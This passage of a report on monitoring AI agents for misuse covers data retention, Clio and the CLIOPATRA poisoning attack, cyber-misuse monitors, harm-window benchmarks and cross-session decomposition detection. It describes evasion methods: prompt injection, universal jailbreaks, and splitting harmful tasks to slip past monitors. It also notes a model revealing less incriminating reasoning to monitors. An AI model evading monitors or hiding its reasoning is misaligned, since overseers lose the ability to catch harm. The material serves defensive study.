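Providers also have to decide whether they may train models on safety logs. Google rules this out for abuse-monitoring data. Taken literally, its rule would prevent it from training a better abuse classifier on confirmed misuse. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train abuse classifiers on flagged conversations. OpenAI does not train on data from its API unless the customer opts in. The case for Anthropic's approach is that real examples of misuse are scarce and a classifier trained on them should make fewer mistakes. But many flagged conversations belong to innocent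 people, and a company cannot easily remove a conversation from a model it has already trained. A reasonable compromise might be to train only on cases a reviewer has confirmed.

### Zero data retention

Law firms, hospitals and banks want zero data retention (ZDR), in which the provider stores neither requests nor answers, because they have promised confidentiality to others. OpenAI grants ZDR to approved customers for some features, but not for its Agents API. A legal exception also covers apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans the images customers send, including screenshots from computer use, and holds suspected material for manual review even under ZDR.

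Zero data retention (ZDR) conflicts with account-level monitoring because a provider that has discarded yesterday's session cannot compare it with today's. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security employee might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Someone who sees only the successful variation cannot tell that the others were sent.

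OpenAI partly makes up for the missing history by being stricter with each request. Customers with ZDR face the usual suspensions on its cyber models, but OpenAI may also block any single request that looks suspicious, sometimes partway through the answer. A false alarm can therefore interrupt a ZDR customer's work immediately, which matters for an agent several hours into a task. The added check still covers only one request at a time, so it does little against an attack split into requests that each look harmless.

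In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this was not enough for its most capable models, and it now requires their data to be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models as Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the restricted Mythos versions of each. The rule applies wherever customers use them, including through other companies' clouds. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that at launch Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic receive and review their data, which no earlier model on Bedrock had required. AWS now keeps and reviews the data itself and does not pass it to Anthropic. This is better for confidentiality, but neither company holds the whole record of an offender who uses both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service.

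Anthropic expected the requirement to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, according to a risk report quoted by Axios, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". In September it nevertheless offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable as a temporary exception, which runs until the end of 2026 on Bedrock. Perhaps Anthropic considered large, well-known companies a small enough risk, or too many of them had refused to use the model.

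### Leaving the logs with the customer

Both companies now propose to monitor history without holding it in readable form. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which the customer keeps its content on its own systems or OpenAI stores it encrypted under a key that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem and can decide whether to act.

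Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, which the company designed with more than 100 businesses and planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find people to review the flags.

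This should work well when the offender is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key, because the company wants to catch them and knows what its staff are supposed to be doing. It works badly if the offender is the customer. The platform used by the chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, and an operator like that would only learn from the flags that it had been noticed. The approach therefore depends heavily on which organisations Anthropic accepts. Under OpenAI's version, OpenAI gets a signal it can act on, but it would have to penalise a customer without having seen what the customer did.

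Separate storage also makes it harder to connect one customer with another. Anthropic argued for retention on the grounds that serious misuse may be spread across accounts. If each customer's log is stored separately, the provider can link two customers only through signals that leave both stores.

OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero data retention on particular models from particular customers. Under one replacement, OpenAI encrypts the retained content and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, for cases of severe risk, staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. This seems a sensible way to limit the intrusion, although the notice also warns a customer who is misusing the model.

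Some of the technology is unfinished. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali discusses confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it, and remote attestation, which proves to an outsider what software is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges, all of which are times when someone would normally want to look inside the system.

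### Clio, and why it is bad at finding one person

Anthropic's Clio was built to learn from conversations without anyone reading them. It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts facets, which are short descriptions of such things as its topic, leaving out private details.
2. Another model turns one of these descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
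3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the conversations into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. A model looks at samples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Before an analyst sees anything, Clio also discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model removes summaries that still contain private information. *Clio* reports that the system assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups.

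These protections are designed to hide individuals, which is a problem when the aim is to find one. If one person spends forty sessions planning a fraud that nobody else is planning, the threshold will filter those sessions out because they all come from one account. When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it therefore switches off the thresholds and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link results to accounts. It does not ban anyone solely because their conversations appear in a particular group. Even then, *Clio* states that the method is not useful for rare patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse. It works best on patterns that span many accounts, such as the network of automated accounts that Anthropic caught generating search-engine spam.

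Clio's ordinary protections have weaknesses too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system. They assumed an attacker who knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's illness. The attacker submits chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together, and hides instructions in them telling the summarising model to reveal the illness. The attacker plants one chat fewer than the minimum group size, so Clio keeps the group only if the target's chat joins it. With artificial medical chats mixed into real ones, the attack revealed the illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it named one. Fewer chats were vulnerable in larger collections.

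Anthropic has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups study usage data through it. Anthropic had Imperial College London audit the privacy of what it shared, and the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations.

They would prefer a formal guarantee. *Urania* (2025) offers differential privacy by releasing only keywords that several conversations share. In its simplest form, differential privacy means that adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the designer picks. Suppose ε is 1, so the factor is about 2.7, and the guarantee covers everything a user has done. If the system would name a given account 0.1% of the time when its holder had done nothing, it could name that account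 at most 0.27% of the time even if every session were an attack. A tool that satisfies this guarantee therefore cannot reliably find an individual offender.

### Summaries that keep the person in view

Hierarchical summarisation, Anthropic's other method, makes the opposite trade-off. A model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can write a report on one user's overall activity, sort it by severity of harm and cite the interactions that support its conclusions. If a reviewer agrees that the reported activity looks bad, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

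The method can flag harms that nobody listed in advance. For instance, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which Anthropic's instructions did not specifically cover. Human raters judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At that accuracy rate, about 12 of 300 summaries for a busy account would be too inaccurate to rely on, and a mistake in one could carry over into the report. Reviewers therefore have good reason to check the original text before they act.

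Summarizing a person's activity does not make them anonymous. A summary covering several weeks may reveal more than any single session it covers, and it takes far less time to read. Sumers and colleagues therefore put the summaries under the same access controls as the original text.

### Financial records and AI conversations in law

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect a customer's bank records, because the customer has already revealed the information to someone else. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Federal agencies now generally need the customer's consent or a formal legal demand to get these records, and they usually have to notify the customer, who can object in court. The Act makes an exception for suspicious activity reports.

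The content of AI conversations appears to get stronger protection. In its report on government requests, Anthropic says US authorities may use a search warrant to obtain content, and a subpoena or certain court orders to obtain a name or email address. A warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, while investigators can often get bank records with a subpoena. The distinction comes from a 1986 statute that Congress wrote for email and remote computing, so how it applies to AI agents is open to argument. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to long-term phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. A log of everything an agent saw on somebody's computer seems to have at least as strong a claim to protection.

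These rules restrain the government but do little to stop a provider from reading its own logs. If Congress required AI companies to scan conversations, as it requires banks to monitor payments, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf and needed warrants. *Miller* largely rules out that constitutional argument for bank records.

European data protection law applies when the provider itself reads users' data. A bank can cite money-laundering laws that require it to monitor customers, but an AI provider will more often have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing misuse and that users' interests don't outweigh it. The provider must also collect no more data than it needs and delete the data once it no longer needs them. The law sets stricter conditions for information about health or political opinions, and it protects other people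 whose emails appear in a screenshot as well as the customer. Under these rules, keeping every screenshot for a month in case one matters is harder to defend than keeping a flagged session.

### The arguments over routine scanning

The civil-liberties objection is that routine scanning treats everyone as a suspect. Police normally need a reason to search a particular person, whereas a monitor reads everyone's sessions to look for one. Cost used to limit such surveillance, but *Clio* puts the price of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. People who know that software reads their sessions may also avoid asking an agent for help with an illness, a divorce or a complaint against their employer.

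Monitoring can also spread from grave harms to lesser ones. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, ran Clio on them and had staff review the resulting groups. Many of the uses were innocent, and most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material. A company may make such a rule for its own product, but reading political conversations to enforce it addresses a much less serious harm than a cyberattack.

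Wrongly flagging conversations can expose the people whom exposure would harm most. *Clio* found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. Once logs exist, others can also demand them. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

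Providers reply that victims are unprotected without monitoring. The people whose data a criminal's agent steals have privacy too, and they never agreed to any terms. Monitoring also protects customers, since a provider that watches an account's traffic can notice when a thief starts using the account's key. Automated reading with restricted human access is less intrusive than letting staff browse conversations, and deleting most content after a month limits what can leak.

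These arguments are convincing for agents that can break into a network on their own, because the harm is severe and the evidence may be spread over weeks. They are weaker for misuse such as spam or campaign leaflets, which hardly justifies keeping a searchable record of everyone's work. A provider could therefore base its retention rules on what a model can do, as Anthropic has begun to do for business customers.

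Consumers have gained less from the new designs. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls exclude its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic developed its customer-held logs for organisations. A practical reason is that an individual has no security team to review flags and might be the one misusing the agent. As a result, a person using an agent to sort through medical bills has to trust the provider with the logs, whereas a bank using the same agent can keep them under its own keys.

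## Detecting harm within one agent session

Once a provider has decided what to record, it must determine whether the agent did anything harmful. A monitor reviews the session first, often while the agent is still working. OpenAI has published test results for the monitor it runs on its own models, and Pramod and colleagues have compared 17 monitor set-ups on simulated sessions.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

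OpenAI described its two-tier monitor for cybersecurity misuse when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The first tier is a fast classifier that decides only whether a piece of text concerns cybersecurity. Text about cybersecurity goes to the second tier, a language model that reasons about it and assigns it to a category. The check ends at the first tier for all other text, which presumably includes most requests to a programming agent. It makes sense to use the reasoning model selectively because it is slower and costs more to run.

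The main categories are:

- Low-risk dual-use activity is legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help an attacker too.
- High-risk dual-use activity includes complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning and having an agent hunt for vulnerabilities, as long as it stops short of stealing data, deploying malware or doing other damage.
- Harmful action is unauthorised or destructive activity on other people's systems, such as stealing passwords, copying out data or running malware.

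OpenAI designed the second tier to identify high-risk dual-use activity and harmful actions so that it can block them. OpenAI also uses the results to send some risky requests to a less capable model, keep a running record of each account's risk, and find cases for its investigators.

The second tier reads the agent's tool calls as well as the conversation, because an agent can do harm while the conversation looks innocuous. In one session that Pramod and colleagues simulated, a user asks an agent to look up a company's employee portal, draft an email to staff from an IT perspective, and open an email account under the name ITemp. The user then asks it to send the email to employees, who reply to the new address with their passwords. Someone in the IT department could have made any of these requests, but the tool calls make an innocent explanation much less likely because they show the agent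 writing to staff from an outside address it has just created.

Reading tool calls also lets the provider stop a click, command or payment by withholding the response that requests it, because the customer's program cannot carry out a request it never receives.

### How often the monitor is wrong

OpenAI tested the first tier on text resembling real traffic and set the threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, so up to a tenth may never reach the second tier. It tested the second tier on deliberately hard cases. Some were jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were borderline between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every case.

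The second tier had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision on user prompts, and 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision on the agent's responses. The monitor missed about one in nine of the responses it should have caught, and about three of every four responses it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to miss fewer dangerous cases.

OpenAI would see different rates in production. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 test responses truly belonged in the two risky categories, a share OpenAI doesn't publish. The monitor would have flagged 89 of them and about 280 of the other 900, a false-positive rate of 31%. That rate should be far lower on real traffic, because OpenAI chose its test cases to be confusing, and most real requests, such as fixing the layout of a web page, would never get past the first tier. Fewer false positives would raise precision, the share of flagged responses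 that are truly risky. But risky requests are also much rarer in real traffic than one in ten, which lowers precision. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

Precision also depends on correct labels. OpenAI acknowledges that experts may disagree about edge cases even when they share a taxonomy, and it has since revised some of the policies that determine what counts as high-risk. A second expert might have agreed with the monitor about some of the supposed false alarms. More testing cannot fully settle these disagreements, because they are partly about how much dual-use help a provider should give to strangers.

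OpenAI has since extended the approach beyond programming agents, beginning with the model in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI measured both tiers working together. The system caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases overall, 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on responses. OpenAI doesn't report precision this time, and it used a different mix of test cases, including conversations supplied by its investigators, so the numbers don't show whether the monitor improved. If "overall" means that the system caught either the prompt or the response, checking prompts adds only 0.8 percentage points to checking responses alone, and the two checks mostly miss the same cases.

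The same system caught 94.8% of the biology cases. Dangerous biology may be easier to distinguish from ordinary work than dangerous hacking is, or the biology test may have been easier.

### Attackers who study the monitor

Adversarial testing measures how well the monitor works against people who are trying to beat it, which a fixed test set cannot do. Before launching GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had outside testers spend 2,151 hours looking for content the second tier should have blocked but didn't. Experts confirmed 132 misses. Other testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on many forbidden requests, and found six that worked on every request they tried. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed another in about ten hours.

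The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cybersecurity testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI had given it the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the classifiers, which a criminal would not have. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects to find more like them. In its own automated testing, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that let the model solve 83% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking off and 10% with it on. After further fixes, the model solved none.

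OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work only once, because a serious cyberattack takes an agent dozens or hundreds of steps. For example, if a monitor catches 79.8% of risky responses and its misses are independent, an attacker who needs five such responses will avoid detection only about once in 3,000 attempts. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a trick that works on one step will probably work on the next.

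Long sessions also produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, again assuming its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 63% of harmless 100-message sessions. An error rate that looks tolerable for a chatbot can therefore be too high for an agent, so a provider needs to measure errors per session as well as per message.

### The harm window

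A monitor can correctly identify a harmful session too late to prevent the harm. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark of about 6,200 simulated sessions partly to measure this. It covers decomposition and prompt injection, and includes harmless sessions for comparison, sessions that mix harmless requests with harmful ones, and sessions in which the agent refuses partway through.

They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. The phishing session has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The window opens at message 25, when the agent starts looking for employees to send the email to. The agent then collects the passwords and logs in to the portal. The window closes at message 68, when it emails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1, where the agent only looks up the portal, would be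 far too early, and a flag at message 71 would be too late.

The window depends on what the agent does, so the same definition works for prompt injection, in which the user has asked for nothing wrong. The median window is two messages for prompt injection and ten for decomposition.

Most of the monitors give each message they check a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the first message to reach a chosen threshold is the first flag. Pramod and colleagues count a monitor as on time only if this first flag falls inside the window. They also require the threshold to be high enough that the monitor flags no more than 10% of harmless sessions.

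### Judging actions instead of content

The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

| What the monitor does | Decomposition: AUC | Caught | Caught on time | Injection: AUC | Caught | Caught on time |
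|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's latest message and judges the action | 0.90 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.92 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads everything and judges the overall intent | 0.96 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extracts quotations from the session, then scores them | 0.95 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

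Judging overall intent worked well on decomposition but was nearly useless on prompt injection, where no threshold kept this monitor's false alarms within 10%. Asking it to judge the agent's current action instead raised the injection score from 0.52 to 0.99 and barely reduced performance on decomposition.

The design of the injection test explains much of this gap. Every injection session contains the malicious text, but a session counts as harmless if the agent ignores the text and finishes the user's task. A monitor that reacts to alarming content will give both harmful and harmless sessions high scores, because they differ only in the agent's behaviour. The score of 0.52 therefore means that the monitor couldn't tell which attacks had worked, though it may have noticed them. A provider needs to know whether an attack worked before interrupting somebody's session.

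The monitor that saw only the agent's latest message still did worse on both threats than the one that judged the same action with the whole session in view. But rereading the whole session whenever a message arrives is expensive. Over 72 messages of equal length, the monitor processes 2,628 messages' worth of text instead of 72. A provider can save money by using a smaller model, which worked fairly well for decomposition. But for injection, the score of the monitor judging actions fell from 0.98 to 0.81 when Pramod and colleagues replaced a model of 27 billion parameters with one of 2 billion.

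### Why good detection scores hid poor timing

Under AUC and recall, a monitor gets credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful session. When the flag had to fall inside the window, the best monitor in the benchmark succeeded in only about half of the decomposition sessions. The true figures may be lower, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

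Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it. Other flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points.

An early flag on a malicious session is not obviously a failure, since an early block prevents the harm and the limit on false alarms already gives harmless users some protection. However, blocking early leaves the provider with weak evidence. If the monitor had stopped the phishing session at message 14, the provider would have a log of someone drafting an email to staff about security, which hardly justifies a ban.

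When the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of sessions on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. That seems right for a monitor that blocks sessions, but when a provider is assessing an account, a refused request can still be evidence about the user, especially if it recurs in other sessions. A refused instruction that came from a web page is not evidence about the user.

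A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and invented all the tools' replies, so the sessions may be tidier than real ones and share patterns that a monitor can exploit. Pramod and colleagues repeated their three core tests with eight other models as monitors, which reduces the concern that Gemma did well only because it recognised its own writing. Language models also placed the start of the window in the decomposition sessions. When two different models labelled the same 40 sessions, they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them, so some of the near misses may be due to labelling errors. The benchmark also doesn't test attackers who adapt to the monitor.

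### Harms that are not on the list

OpenAI's second tier can sort activity only into its existing categories. The first tier narrows the search further by passing on only text about cybersecurity or, in OpenAI's later systems, biology and chemistry. It would probably have missed the fake dating apps described earlier, since romantic conversation belongs to none of these subjects. OpenAI has other rules and safeguards for fraud, but a high recall figure for this monitor doesn't measure how well those work.

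Pramod and colleagues found the same problem in guard models, ready-made classifiers that check text against a written policy. They tested Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, and neither has a category for an agent that has obeyed an injected instruction. Adding a category is easy once somebody has thought of the harm. An open-ended method such as Anthropic's summaries can detect harms nobody listed, but it produces a report for a person to review rather than a quick decision to block.

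Attackers can also exploit the monitor's risk categories through decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into smaller requests. OpenAI lists this as an under-studied risk because an attacker might get useful help from many requests that the monitor correctly labels low-risk. Reading the whole session helps detect decomposition, unless the attacker spreads the requests over several sessions.

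### Blocking now or reviewing later

The value of catching harm quickly depends on what the agent is about to do. If a monitor stops the phishing session at message 25, no employee receives the email. If it detects the phishing only after the passwords have arrived, the company can still reset them, provided someone warns it. A reviewer who opens the log the next morning can close the account and help the company limit the damage, but cannot get back the data sent at message 68.

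A monitor may have even less time to act under prompt injection. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* gives the example of an agent summarising a page of product reviews. Hidden text on the page claims that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator and tells the agent to call its payment tool. The agent could read the page and pay in consecutive steps, so a monitor running a few messages behind would be too late to stop the payment. A card company might reverse the charge, but an instant bank transfer is much harder to recover.

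When blocking happens in real time, each check may delay the agent, and a false alarm interrupts an innocent customer's work. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it produces text. If the classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. This delays only suspicious responses. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases on its more capable models.

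OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that runs in the background. It checks whether the agent is exceeding its user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission, and can pause or end the conversation. It covers all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says takes significant computing power. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests that aren't linked to earlier ones, the monitor can alert the customer but not automatically pause the work.

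The background monitor also reads the agent's private reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could secretly do something unwanted during a legitimate task, monitors were much more reliable when they had access to its reasoning as well as its actions. The test didn't involve misuse by a customer, but it suggests that a monitor should judge actions with as much context as it can get. Access to reasoning may become less useful, since OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information there.

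According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a paused action and let the agent continue, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI expects its safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Asking the user makes sense when an injected instruction has diverted the agent, because the user would be the victim, but it doesn't prevent misuse, because someone running a phishing session would approve the next step. To stop misuse, a provider needs a block that the user cannot lift, so it has to be more careful about false alarms.

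A provider could run its most careful check before an agent pays someone, sends data outside the customer's systems or deletes files, and use a background monitor for drafting and reading. Banks similarly screen card payments for fraud before approving them but look for money laundering mostly in completed transactions. A bank always knows when it is about to make a payment, but a provider may not recognise an irreversible step in time to check it, because an agent with a command line can send stolen data out through what looks like an ordinary web request.

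## Adding up evidence across an account's sessions

A bank that looks at one day at a time can easily miss structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. A 1988 ruling in the U.S. Treasury's *Appendix A to Part 103—Administrative Rulings* describes a customer who came in every day and bought cashier's cheques with $9,000 to $9,900 in cash, trying to go to different tellers.

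Someone using an AI agent can split a harmful task across sessions by asking for one part in each, so the provider has to combine evidence from the account's history.

### How banks add up cash

According to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2021), a bank totals the cash it knows one person has paid in at any of its domestic branches in a single day, and separately totals the cash taken out. If either total is over $10,000, the bank reports it as one transaction. The cheque buyer stayed under that figure every day, so the bank would not have reported them under this rule.

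Over longer periods the bank has to consider the customer's purpose. FFIEC's *Appendix G* defines transactions as structuring if the customer aims to evade the report, whatever the amounts and however many days or banks they involve. A customer can therefore break the law without reaching $10,000 at one bank in one day. But a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday may have done nothing wrong. FFIEC tells banks not to assume structuring in that case, and to look at the account's history and whatever else they know about the customer.

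FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and the banking regulators addressed the subject again in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank need not file a suspicious activity report just because transactions come close to $10,000. It has to file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that something unlawful is going on.

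Banks also have to decide whose cash to add together. If one person owns several separately incorporated businesses, FFIEC presumes they are independent, so the bank totals their cash separately. The bank combines the totals if it concludes that the owner does not run the businesses separately, for instance because the same employees staff them at one address or because one business repeatedly pays another's bills.

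### What an attacker gains by splitting a task

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and used separate software to split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive, such as mapping a system or checking that credentials worked. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. Detection was easier for the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, because each simulated attack took place within one session.

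Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting helps. They gave a simple agent tools for searching the web, fetching pages, sending email, saving files and starting a server. They then divided two harmful goals, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, into parts and delivered the parts in three ways:

- In the single-turn runs, one message contained all the parts.
- In the multi-turn runs, the parts arrived one after another in the same conversation.
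- In the multi-session runs, each part went to a fresh agent, which received nothing from the others except any output it needed to continue.

Isak and Dressman did 1,080 runs, testing every combination of nine models, two goals and three delivery methods 20 times. A language model scored the combined output of each run against a checklist, and a run succeeded if it met half the items. The average success rate was 18.7% in a single turn, 26% over several turns and 37.4% across sessions, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the parts of the task were spread out, which is consistent with a model refusing more often when its input reveals what the parts add up to.

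The 37.4% success rate can include half-finished phishing kits, so it is not the rate at which attackers got everything they wanted. Some of the scoring was also odd. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a login page, but the scoring model credited it with a feature of the page in 21.7% of its phishing runs. Such stray points could not by themselves have turned a failure into a success. The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol met none of the criteria for the petrol bomb in any run, while splitting the task made no meaningful difference to the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

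Other research found a much larger effect on a model that refuses strictly. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that safety-trained models usually refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. A weak model got 50.6% right by breaking each question into innocent-looking ones, putting those to GPT-5 and combining the answers. Splitting helped less than some ordinary jailbreaks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already scored 64.7% when asked directly. Splitting therefore seems to help attackers most when a model is good at refusing the whole task, so a provider that improves its refusals may have more need to look across sessions.

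### Ways to keep an account's history

The simplest approach is to judge each session separately and keep the verdicts. This catches misuse only if at least one session looks bad on its own.

A running score lets weak signals accumulate. After each period, the provider multiplies the account's old score by a decay factor and adds the suspicion scores of the new sessions:

new total = decay factor × old total + new suspicion

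Suppose the monitor scores sessions from 0 to 10 and the provider halves each account's running total every week. An attacker who runs one session a week, each scoring 3, approaches a total of 6, because 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on adds up to 6. A consultant who runs twenty sessions a week, each scoring 1, approaches 40. Any threshold low enough to flag the attacker would also flag the consultant.

Counting only the higher scores would help with the consultant. A monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues does something like this with groups of similar sessions from different accounts. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group, and a language model examines the group only if a minimum number of sessions also score above a certain level. But a total still doesn't show why the sessions scored points. Two sessions that each score 3 might contain the same part of an attack, or two parts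 that complete it.

The provider can instead keep some of the text and have a model read it. Before chatbots became common, researchers were already storing users' past queries to protect image classifiers. An attacker trying to fool one typically sends it many slightly altered copies of the same picture, so in 2020 Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed comparing each new query with the account's earlier ones. By 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues had shown that attackers who adapted could still get past such defences. The parts of a phishing kit are harder to link this way, because a login page and an email don't look alike.

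For language models, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried a rolling window of a user's latest queries, fewer than 100. An attacker could push harmful queries out of the window by sending enough harmless ones, so the researchers then kept the 30 most suspicious queries from the user's whole history, which harmless queries could not displace so easily. Using these saved queries instead of judging each query individually raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller model that they had trained for the task. Attackers who mixed in harmless queries could still increase false alarms considerably.

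A more basic problem is that a compressed history of this kind keeps whatever looked most suspicious when it arrived, but a login page may not look suspicious until the same user asks for an email that links to it. Isak and Dressman therefore propose that a provider record what an account has obtained, whether or not it looked harmful at the time.

### Magnet's capability inventory

Magnet starts with a list of components that experts wrote for each kind of attack. After every session, a language model reads the agent's outputs and marks each component 1 if the session produced it and 0 if it didn't. The model doesn't read the user's requests, because a user can present almost anything as homework or a film prop, but a password-stealing page works the same way whatever reason the user gave.

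Here is a made-up example in which phishing needs four components:

| | Login form | Email template | Email-sending code | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Account's inventory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The inventory is the bitwise OR of the three sessions, which puts a 1 in any column where at least one session has a 1, so 1000 OR 0010 OR 1001 = 1011. The account now has three of the four components. If the provider flags accounts at k of n components, with k = 3 and n = 4, it flags this one, although no single session produced more than two. Adding a hundred harmless sessions marked 0000, or another login form, would not change the inventory.

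A reviewer can also see why the account was flagged, because the alert lists the components and can point to the sessions they came from. A running score of 14.5 would give the reviewer much less to check.

### How much the inventory improves detection

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model for all three. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and F1.

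| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

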